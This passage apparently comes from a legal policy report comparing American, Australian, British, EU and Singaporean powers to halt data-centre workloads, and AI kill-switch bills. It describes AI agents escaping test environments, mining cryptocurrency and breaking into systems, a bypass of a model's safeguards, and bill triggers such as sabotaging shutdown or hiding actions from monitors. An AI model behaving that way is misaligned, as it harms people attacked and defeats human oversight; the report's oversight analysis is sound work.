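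The rule creates different obligations for suppliers and operators:

- **A chip supplier** must refuse to ship to such a data centre until it has a licence.
- **An overseas data centre that already has the chips** needs a licence before it starts providing more than the threshold to these customers. Without one, it has to turn the customer away or keep the service below the threshold.
- **A data centre that was already providing this much before the rule** must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by February 17, 2027, if it wants to continue.

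The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens operators in the last group with "future export restrictions" if they carry on without a licence. An operator that ignores the deadline risks losing its supply of new chips. That is a strong reason to stop, but it works more slowly than an order to switch off a job. As recently as May, the bureau had said that its guidance at that time did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using chips, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the bureau had not defined "bona fide".

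The rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing it uses. What the job does hardly matters, except that commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt. The rule would cover a Chinese company training a harmless weather model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not a French company training a model to attack power stations on the same machines.

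An alert can still matter if it reveals the real customer. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. Suppose an operator investigates odd traffic and discovers that a Singaporean reseller is passing the computing power of 2,000 chips to a company in Shanghai. The operator can no longer treat the reseller as the only customer, because the rule also covers indirect access.

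The rule also does little about machines inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. One American company can sell chips to another for use in Ohio without doing any of these.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president much broader authority once he declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury Department usually exercises this power by putting people on a sanctions list, and American companies must immediately stop doing business with them.

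Since 2015, one of these emergencies has covered malicious hacking from abroad. If Treasury lists a foreign hacker who rents servers from an American provider, the provider has to stop the service, whatever its contract says. All of the customer's jobs have to stop, so the provider doesn't need to work out which are dangerous.

Treasury can block property before it finishes investigating, because Congress amended the law in 2001 to allow blocking "during the pendency of an investigation". This is the closest federal law comes to a power to freeze first and investigate afterwards. In February 2006 Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that Treasury had violated the Constitution by acting without a warrant and without giving the charity adequate notice or a meaningful chance to respond.

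The foreign interest can be indirect, so the act covers an American shell company with a hidden foreign owner, but not an American startup with no foreign owners. The act is difficult to apply to an escaped AI agent because Treasury lists people and organisations, and it may be unclear whether a foreign national is behind the agent. The act also exempts "informational materials". Two federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a customer might argue that it covers model weights too.

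Commerce Department rules based on the same act cover foreign technology in American networks. The department can prohibit transactions in communications and computing services from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, if the transactions pose an undue risk. It could use the rules against a Chinese cloud company operating in the United States, but not to halt a suspicious workload run by an American customer of an American provider.

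The procedure is also slow. Commerce normally makes an initial decision, allows 30 days for a response and then makes a final one. In June 2024 it banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, but let Kaspersky keep sending updates to existing customers until September 29. In January 2024 Commerce also proposed a rule that would let it restrict foreign customers' accounts at American cloud providers, but the rule cannot take effect until the department makes it final.

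### Communications, defence production and federal networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called an internet kill switch. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he may close "any facility or station for wire communication". That might cover the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, but it is much less clear that it covers the computers inside, which are mostly used for calculation. Proclaiming a threat of war would also be a disproportionate response to one suspicious account. In other emergencies, the section gives the president power over radio stations and some transmitting devices, which would not help to halt a data-centre workload.

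The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. In principle, an official could require a cloud provider to give its GPUs to a military project, and the provider would have to stop other jobs to make room. But the government would be commandeering the capacity for that project, and would have to show that national defence needed it. Using the act only to keep the machines idle would rest on a new and doubtful interpretation. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so an official has to check that they are still in force.

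The law on federal networks comes closest to the right standard. Under section 3553(h) of title 44 of the U.S. Code, the Department of Homeland Security can issue an emergency directive over a "known or reasonably suspected" threat to an agency's information security, and in practice its cybersecurity agency, CISA, does so. On December 13, 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion network-management software, CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day.

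A directive like that could stop a federal agency's suspicious workload within hours, even if a contractor ran it. But it binds only federal civilian agencies. CISA can warn a private company that its AI agent is attacking a hospital, and offer to help, but it cannot order the company or its cloud provider to stop the agent.

| Power | What the government needs | What it can stop | What it misses |
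|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | A risk that an export or service will reach a prohibited use or user | The export or service, until Commerce grants a licence | Jobs with no export and no link to a prohibited foreign use |
| Temporary denial order | An imminent export violation | Dealings in exported goods and technology with the named party | Purely domestic computing |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Knowledge that a covered company will get computing above the threshold | Chip shipments, and large-scale service from overseas data centres | Other customers, and chips that stay in the United States |
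| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency and a foreign interest in the property | All business with the blocked party | Customers with no foreign interest |
| Rules on foreign technology | An undue risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Use or sale of that technology | American technology |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed state or threat of war | Communication lines | Probably the computers themselves |
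| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Other work that is in the way of a priority order | A halt for its own sake |
| CISA emergency directive | A known or reasonably suspected threat to an agency | Workloads of federal civilian agencies | Private customers |

### When officials only ask

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secret communications, asked leading AI laboratories to pause some of their research. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

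On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and to limit any future work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had paused too. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had come almost to a standstill in November (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei was less sure that every laboratory had complied.

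The NSA has no general power to halt private research, so a company that refused would not have broken the law. The laboratories had their own reasons to agree, since they had reported the problem themselves and would not want to be blamed for breaking the internet's encryption. But they had also seen Anthropic lose its two best models because of a letter in June. On the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. HSF Kramer doubts that cooperation is voluntary when export controls may follow a refusal.

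The NSA is now considering formal restrictions. The ideas include security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work and an early look for the agency at important findings, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Such requirements would need a legal basis. Export control is an obvious candidate because the regulations already cover encryption technology, but it would again be hard to apply to research that stays inside the United States.

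An informal request has advantages when a discovery is dangerous. Officials can make it in an afternoon, adjust it as they learn more, and avoid publishing an order that foreign spies could use to work out where to look. VandeHei calls the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Lutnick's June letter had faults, but it also had a date, a signature and legal grounds that a court could examine. An informal request may have none of these, and outsiders may not learn of it for months.

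A cloud provider that receives such a request still needs a contractual right to suspend the customer's workload. It should ask the official to put the request in writing, say whether it is an order, and name any statute it relies on. Without that record, the provider may later have to defend the suspension as entirely its own decision.

### A power switch in Texas

Texas requires a physical means of cutting off large data centres, but to manage electricity shortages rather than to stop suspicious workloads. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more at one site, enough to run and cool around 50,000 H100 chips. If such a site connects to the grid after December 31, 2025, it must have equipment that lets the utility cut its power when the grid operator orders blackouts because of a shortage. Some critical industrial users are exempt.

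Before a shortage gets that bad, the grid operator can, with reasonable notice, require large sites that have backup generators to start them or use less power. A data centre that starts its generators can keep computing, so this measure can relieve the grid without stopping any jobs.

Under Texas Senate Bill 6, which some people called a kill switch for data centres, the equipment that can cut a site's grid supply may be used only to keep the grid stable. The grid operator decides whether electricity is short, and has no reason to know what the computers are doing. If a federal official asked a Texas utility to stop a dangerous training run, the utility would have the equipment to cut the power, but it would need authority from outside Senate Bill 6, such as a court order.

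## Powers of other governments over data centres

Several governments outside the United States have laws for the companies that run data centres. Most of these laws aim to keep essential services running, so they are better suited to stopping an agent that is attacking a power company than a dangerous model still in training. The model does not yet threaten an essential service, and stopping the cluster it runs on might disrupt one, for example by taking a hospital's records offline.

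### Australia: information, action, intervention

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including data storage and processing. Since December 2021, Part 3A of the act has let the federal government step in when a company cannot or will not deal with a serious cyber incident. In 2024 Parliament extended most of Part 3A to other emergencies, such as fires and floods. The procedure for these "government assistance measures" has six steps:

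1. The head of the Department of Home Affairs applies to the home affairs minister for an authorisation.
2. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it has affected or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. Finally, no other federal or state regulatory system may offer a practical and effective response.
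3. The minister can authorise an information-gathering direction, which obliges a company to tell the department what it knows.
4. The minister can authorise an action direction, which orders a company to do something or to stop doing it. The company must be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The order must also be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. The minister has to consult the company first, unless the delay would make the order ineffective.
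5. If an action direction would not work, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-security agency, to intervene. Its staff can then work on the machines themselves, for example by changing software, deleting data or disconnecting a computer from its network. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree, and the incident must be a cyber incident.
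6. The authorisation expires after 20 days at most. The minister must revoke it earlier if it is no longer needed, and can issue a new one if the conditions still apply.

The minister does not have to try each measure in turn. In an emergency, the minister can give the authorisation orally and put it in writing within 48 hours. The government could therefore complete the procedure on the day of an alert.

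Suppose an agent on a rented GPU cluster in Sydney is attacking a large hospital. The cluster may not count as critical infrastructure, because a data centre generally qualifies only if it serves governments or holds important data for other critical businesses. But the hospital does qualify, and this lets the minister give directions to companies elsewhere in the 11 sectors. The minister could therefore order the GPU provider to pause the agent, but not if the provider is ready to do so voluntarily. The act is mainly useful when a provider refuses, cannot be reached or does not know how to stop the job.

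Disobeying an action direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of roughly A$40,000, or both. Companies that comply in good faith have legal immunity. The department must report its use of the measures to a parliamentary committee, but no case of an action direction or an intervention is publicly known.

Part 3A can be used only if an incident is happening or about to happen. An older power in section 32 of the same act requires only a risk that someone will do something prejudicial to security in connection with a critical asset. The minister can order the asset's owner or operator to act, but must first negotiate in good faith and obtain an adverse security assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The company normally has 28 days to comment, though the minister can shorten this in urgent cases. "Security" here means matters such as espionage, sabotage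 and foreign interference. A cluster secretly working for a foreign intelligence service might qualify, but an agent misbehaving without anyone's instruction probably would not.

### United Kingdom: powers still in a bill

Britain's nearest equivalent is Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers give companies directions for national security reasons. The bill entered the House of Commons in November 2025 and moved to the House of Lords on June 17, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It had not become law by October 19, when the government tabled an amendment on AI. Ministers can use a Part 4 power only once the bill has received royal assent and the relevant clause has come into force. Many of the reforms also need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an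 act, according to the law firm Travers Smith in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

The main power is in clause 43. A minister could order a company to do or not do a particular thing if a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, put national security at risk. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. The wording that the government proposed in August defines a compromise to include "any unauthorised access to, interference with or exploitation of the system" (quoted in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)).

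This would cover an agent that had broken out of its rented machines and into the provider's control systems. It would less clearly cover an agent that used a London data centre only as a base for attacking a hospital. The hospital's systems would be compromised, so a minister could give the hospital orders, but the data centre might be working normally. Government lawyers could argue that someone was exploiting the data centre's systems without authority, but the customer would reply that it was entitled to use machines it had paid for. Australia's act avoids this problem by expressly allowing directions about assets other than the one the incident has hit.

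Small sites could also fall outside the bill. It would regulate data centres with a rated load of at least one megawatt, enough for several hundred H100 chips, or ten megawatts if a business runs the site only for itself. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed letting Ofcom, the communications regulator, add smaller sites if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life. The government's August amendments would extend clause 43 beyond regulated companies to others that carry on essential activities or supply what those activities depend on. Ministers would first have to name or describe those companies in regulations that both houses of Parliament approve. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect at once, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both houses approved them. Anything a minister had already done under them would remain valid.

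#### Orders to stop using a supplier

The August amendments would also create "vendor-related directions", which target a company's supplier. A minister could give one if using the supplier's goods or services could create a risk to national security. Nobody would need to show that the supplier had broken the law or that an attack was under way. The direction could require the company to stop using a service, or to remove, disable or modify equipment. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), a transcript of the committee debate, records that David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat MP, tried to add similar wording to clause 43 in February.

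If ministers distrusted an AI agent used by several electricity companies, they could order those companies to switch it off, but the agent's servers would keep running for everyone else. Such an order would also be poorly suited to a data-centre landlord, because the landlord sells services to the customer whose workload looks suspicious rather than buying from it.

Before giving a vendor-related direction, the minister would have to consult the company and the supplier where practicable, unless that would harm national security. The minister could also forbid the company to reveal that the direction exists. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, notes that the published notice would have to name the company that received the direction but not the supplier, and that the government would have no duty to send the supplier a copy. A supplier could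 therefore lose customers without learning why. The minister for cyber security, Liz Lloyd, defended the powers as a way to "act before a threat materialises, not just after the damage is done".

Directions under Part 4 would have no fixed end date, although ministers could change or revoke them. Clause 43 directions would go before Parliament unless publication would harm national security, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53*. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 48*, it could also face penalties of £100,000 a day until it complied.

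Nobody has used these powers, but the vendor rules adapt a telecoms law that the government has used against Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. In October 2022 ministers ordered 35 telecoms operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A five-year deadline suits equipment on thousands of masts, but the bill requires only a "reasonable period", which could be minutes for pausing a job on a rented server.

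#### The October amendment on AI

In early September, UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On October 12, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and would consider how the bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Specialists can advise a provider quickly, but they still need a legal power if the provider refuses to act on their advice.

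The amendment followed a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents occur and preventing repeats, and reports that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more critical, arguing that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both descriptions can be accurate, because investigators need access to the system that caused an incident to explain it. But testing a model does not stop it from running, and how quickly the government could impose a restriction after a worrying test will depend largely on the secondary legislation. A cross-party group of peers has separately proposed "last-resort" powers to shut down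 data centres and AI systems.

#### What ministers and regulators have already

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 already cover larger cloud providers. The Information Commissioner can order a provider to correct a failing if there are reasonable grounds to believe it has neglected its security duties. This power covers the provider's own security, so a well-run provider with a dangerous customer may not have breached the regulations.

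In an emergency, UK ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations, which in principle could order a data centre to shut down. The act applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The emergency can be imminent rather than under way, but the need must be urgent and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. No government has ever used this part of the act, even during the COVID pandemic, and an unexplained alert about one customer would be a weak reason to use it for the first time.

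### European Union: products and security duties

Two main EU laws might apply. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems much as other EU laws regulate products. The NIS2 directive regulates the security of important companies, including cloud providers and data-centre operators.

#### The AI Act

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, and has been able to enforce the rules on them since August 2, 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office can then evaluate the model through its programming interface or source code, and may discuss remedies with the developer.

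Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A serious risk can justify a request even without a proven breach. But the alert, evaluation and discussion are likely to take weeks at least, and an escaped agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

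National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products built with models. An authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it orders the company responsible to correct the problem or take the system off the market, within 15 working days at most. Once the act's rules for high-risk systems apply, it can also act against a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, policing and running power grids, and would not normally include a programming agent like ROME.

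The act distinguishes between withdrawing a system, which keeps it from reaching new users, and recalling it, which can require the company to disable copies that customers are already using. A recall is therefore the measure that could stop a running agent.

Orders under the AI Act go to the companies that develop, sell or use AI, and not normally to the company that rents out the machines. As a partial exception, EU product-safety law lets a national authority require an internet service provider to restrict access to the website or app through which people use a system, if the system poses a serious risk and nothing else would be effective. The public could then no longer reach the system, but its servers could keep computing.

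The act largely does not cover training runs, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into use. It does cover tests in real-world conditions. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a level at which the act presumes that the model may pose systemic risks. The Commission may therefore learn of the largest models before they are finished, but the notice does not give it the power to pause training.

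#### NIS2

NIS2 comes closer to authorising an emergency halt. Under Article 32, national authorities must be able to give large cloud and data-centre providers binding instructions, including on measures needed "to prevent or remedy an incident". An incident is an event that compromises data or the services a computer system offers. If an agent is trying to break into its host's control system, the authority could tell the provider to pause the agent before it succeeds.

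Normally the authority must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow a reasonable time for a reply. It can skip this step in a properly justified case where waiting would hinder immediate action. An authority that does so should record what it expected to happen if it waited, since the exception depends on that.

The rules are weaker for medium-sized providers, which may include many specialist GPU clouds. An authority generally supervises these companies only after it receives evidence or an indication that they are not complying with the directive. A customer's strange workload does not in itself indicate that the provider has neglected its duties. The directive does not cover most small companies.

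NIS2 is a directive, so each member state must write these powers into its own law, and an official must cite the national statute. For a large provider that neglects its main security duties, states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also allow repeated penalties to make a company comply. Separately, EU law requires a hosting service that restricts a customer to give that customer a statement of reasons.

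#### A precedent from data protection

European officials have used privacy law to stop an AI service before finishing an investigation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets national authorities temporarily ban a company from processing personal data. On March 30, 2023, Italy's authority imposed such a ban on OpenAI with immediate effect, because it suspected that ChatGPT was using Italians' data unlawfully and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later after making changes.

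The case shows that a European regulator can act within hours when its statute allows provisional orders. The choice of law also shaped the result. The authority had to base its order on personal data, and OpenAI's models kept running for users elsewhere. A cluster that trained on computer code and simulated attacks might process very little personal data, so a privacy regulator would have no convincing reason to stop it.

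### Singapore: resilience licences and older emergency powers

Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. It creates a licence for data centres that need at least 10 megawatts for their computing equipment, and for cloud providers that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres cross one of these thresholds, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). A separate licence covers energy efficiency at sites of three megawatts or more.

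Companies with the larger licence must protect their sites and systems, plan for disasters, and report certain disruptions and cyber incidents to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. The bill Parliament passed left the details to later codes of practice and secondary legislation.

These duties concern how reliably the operator runs its service, not what its customers compute. IMDA could penalise a cloud provider for having no plan to recover from a fire or a misconfiguration, but the duties that Lee describes do not include stopping a suspicious training run. They could even make a provider more hesitant to suspend a workload, because if it takes down a bank's website by mistake while suspending another customer, it may have to report its own action as a disruption.

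Singapore officials would do better to use the Cybersecurity Act 2018 for an order about a particular workload. It defines a cybersecurity threat as activity on or through a computer, "whether known or suspected", that may imminently endanger the security of that computer or another. If the threat is serious enough, for example because it creates a real risk of disrupting an essential service, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can investigate it under section 20. Officers can tell a person to take remedial measures or cease an activity, and the act's examples include temporarily disconnecting infected computers from a network. Anyone who disobeys can be fined S$25,000 and imprisoned for two years.

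Section 23 goes further by letting the minister sign a certificate that directs any person or organisation to take specified measures. The measures must be necessary to prevent, detect or counter a serious and imminent threat to an essential service, national security, public safety or one of several other interests. The recipient does not need to hold a licence or run critical infrastructure, so a small GPU provider could receive a certificate. Disobedience can lead to a fine of S$50,000 and ten years in prison. Neither section requires officials to consult the company first or sets an expiry date, so officials can act quickly, but the customer depends on them to end the halt.

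### Suspicion, incident or breach

The powers differ most in what an official must have before giving an order. The British entries in this table describe what the bill proposes.

| Power | Who decides | What they need first | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, assistance measures | Home affairs minister | An incident that has happened, is happening or is imminent | A company in one of the 11 sectors |
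| Australia, section 32 | Home affairs minister | A security risk and an adverse ASIO assessment | The owner or operator of a critical asset |
| UK, clause 43 | A senior minister | A compromise or threatened compromise that puts national security at risk | Regulated companies and others named in regulations |
| UK, vendor-related direction | A senior minister | A possible national security risk from a supplier | The supplier's customers |
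| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | A breach or a systemic risk | The model's developer |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | National authority | A breach, or danger from a high-risk system | The company that develops, sells or uses the system |
| NIS2, large providers | National authority | A breach, or an incident to prevent or remedy | The provider |
| NIS2, medium-sized providers | National authority | Evidence or an indication of a breach | The provider |
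| Singapore, section 20 | Commissioner of Cybersecurity | A serious threat, known or suspected | Any person who receives the order |
| Singapore, section 23 | Minister | A serious and imminent threat | Any person or organisation named |

Singapore's officials can act on the least evidence, because section 20 requires only suspected activity. Clause 43 would allow British ministers to act on a threat, and NIS2 lets authorities act to prevent an incident at a large provider. Australia's assistance measures are available only if an incident is at least imminent. Regulators can issue orders to medium-sized providers under NIS2, and to cloud providers under Britain's 2018 regulations, only if they have reason to believe that the provider has neglected its own duties.

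Most powers that can be used on suspicion still require a suspected danger to particular computers or services. They would be hard to use against the shell company from the earlier example, which rents GPUs to train a model that may later help people break into power stations. In Sydney, the minister would need ASIO's assessment and a critical asset to use section 32, because there is no incident yet. In Frankfurt, the AI Act exempts the development work, and NIS2 does not help because the training compromises no data or service. In Singapore, the government would struggle to call the threat imminent if the training run had three months left. British ministers might have the best argument once Part 4 is in force, but they would have to explain which systems the unfinished model threatened.

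The ROME alert would be much easier to act on, because an official could cite a threat to specific machines without knowing who or what was behind it.

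## Bills that would let ministers or officials shut down AI systems

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to get two of Anthropic's models off the market, because no statute let an official order their removal directly. That summer, legislators in Washington and London proposed powers specific to AI systems. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

The U.S. *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917. Lieu's office posted a draft dated July 13.

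In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, proposed new clause 12 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would give a minister "last-resort powers" to close data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

| Point | AI Kill Switch Act | New clause 12, June version |
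|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A senior minister |
| Trigger | A determination that a "covered incident" has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
| Which AI systems | Those developed with more than $100 million of computing | Those available to many people in the UK or to essential services |
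| Who must prepare | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from the technology | Data-centre operators |
| Possible measures | Any proportionate action, from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre |
| Evidence | The company must preserve model weights and telemetry | No duty to preserve, but an incident report before restarting |
| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |
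| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, and review by a federal appeals court | High Court, which can cancel requirements or order compensation |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions | A criminal offence, with no sentence specified |

### What must have happened first

Under the American bill, the Secretary can give an order only after determining that an incident has already occurred. Four kinds count:

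- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. One example is a model that gains access to its own weights without permission.

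Only the second requires someone to have been harmed. If ROME and its developer had been large enough for the bill to apply, the Secretary could probably have acted once the engineers had traced the cryptocurrency mining to the agent. The first firewall alert would not have been enough, because nobody could yet attribute the activity to an AI system.

Some of the bill's supporters describe a broader power. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). In the bill, the words "credible risk" appear in a passage about the tools that companies must build. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring a graduated set of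 tools, such as ones that slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move users to an earlier version. A company could use these tools as soon as it saw a credible risk, but the Secretary could not order it to use them until an incident had occurred.

The sponsors also say that the bill addresses two recent cases, the break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models and the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It fits the break-in better, though not perfectly. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI could have argued that the scanning that triggered the June 27 alert was part of that test. The argument would be much weaker for the break-in, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.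 The Secretary could therefore probably have stepped in after the break-in, but not at the alert two weeks earlier.

Researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. A dangerous ability with weak safeguards is not a covered incident, so the Commerce Department would still have needed its export controls unless officials had other evidence.

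The British clause requires a minister to have reasonable grounds to believe three things. There must be a security or operational compromise of computer systems that essential activities rely on. The use or operation of an AI system must have caused or contributed to it. And the compromise must pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of one of the following:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
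- significant damage to the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

The minister can be wrong about any of this, as long as the grounds are reasonable. But a threatened compromise is not enough, although it would be enough for a direction under Part 4 of the same bill.

The clause applies whether the AI system acted by itself or a person directed it. The American bill is less clear about whether it covers attacks that a person directs. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a power company, the agent is pursuing the goal its operator intended. The government could argue that the developer never intended that goal, and the phrase "developer or operator" allows both readings.

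### Why the American bill may not bind the cloud provider

The Secretary's orders go to a "covered entity". To qualify, an entity must operate the AI technology or a system that incorporates it, and must make the technology available to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar means. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

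A cloud provider that only rents GPUs to an AI developer probably meets none of these, because the developer runs the model and sells access to it. The Secretary could order the developer to shut the model down. But if the developer refused, or had lost control of the model, the bill would give the Secretary no clear power to make the provider cut off the machines. This gap is serious because the bill is meant for AI systems that escape their developers' control.

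Some cloud companies also sell access to large models through their own services, which may make them covered entities. They still would not be answerable for every job in their data centres, because the Secretary may give orders to "the covered entity at issue", and the shutdown tools a company must maintain are for its own technology.

The department could try to close the gap itself, because it would have to update the definitions of a covered entity and a covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. If it added companies that only rent out machines, those companies could argue in court that it had rewritten the requirements Congress chose.

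The revenue threshold also leaves out some developers. A laboratory could spend $1 billion on a model and use it internally for a year before selling anything. The bill would not apply to that laboratory, however the model behaved, unless its other AI business met the threshold.

The computing threshold counts the cost of the computing already used to develop a system, so it may not cover a model early in training. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour. A cluster of 2,000 chips then uses $96,000 of computing a day and takes almost three years to reach $100 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips takes 21 days. The department would price the computing at the current market rate for cloud services, so when chips become cheaper to rent, a developer can do more training before reaching the threshold.

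### A hidden workload run by an unknown customer

Suppose an unknown customer uses a shell company to rent 2,000 GPUs, trains a hacking agent on them and sends it to break into electricity companies. The customer does not offer the agent to anyone else.

Neither proposal helps while the agent is still in training, because the American one requires a covered incident and the British one requires a compromise, and neither has occurred at that stage.

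Once the attack begins, the American bill still doesn't apply to this customer, who has neither outside users nor revenue from the agent. It doesn't apply to the provider either, which does not operate the agent. But if the agent depends on a model that a large developer serves from its own systems, the Secretary could order that developer to suspend the customer's account, as long as the attack counted as a covered incident. The agent might keep running on another model.

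The British clause rightly puts duties directly on the data-centre operator, so officials would not need to know who the customer was. But it applies only to AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, which it defines as systems made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers and operators of essential services. The customer's agent is not made available to anyone, so the clause would not cover it. The definition of an emergency uses the same words, so the minister could not close the data centre either, even if electricity companies were under attack.

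In August three peers revived the clause in the House of Lords with different wording, published in UK Parliament's list of proposed amendments. Their version covers a compromise caused by an AI system "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale". The hidden agent would meet that description, so the minister could declare an emergency. But the minister could still shut down only data centres and AI systems deployed on a substantial scale, and a private agent is neither. To stop one customer's agent, the minister would have to close the whole data centre, including every other tenant's machines.

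The operator would have a strong reason to pause the customer's job before a shutdown, if it could identify the job. A minister with the narrower powers in Part 4 might also be able to order the pause directly.

### Carrying out an order

As soon as practicable after receiving an American order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the operating data that the system sends back), tell users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

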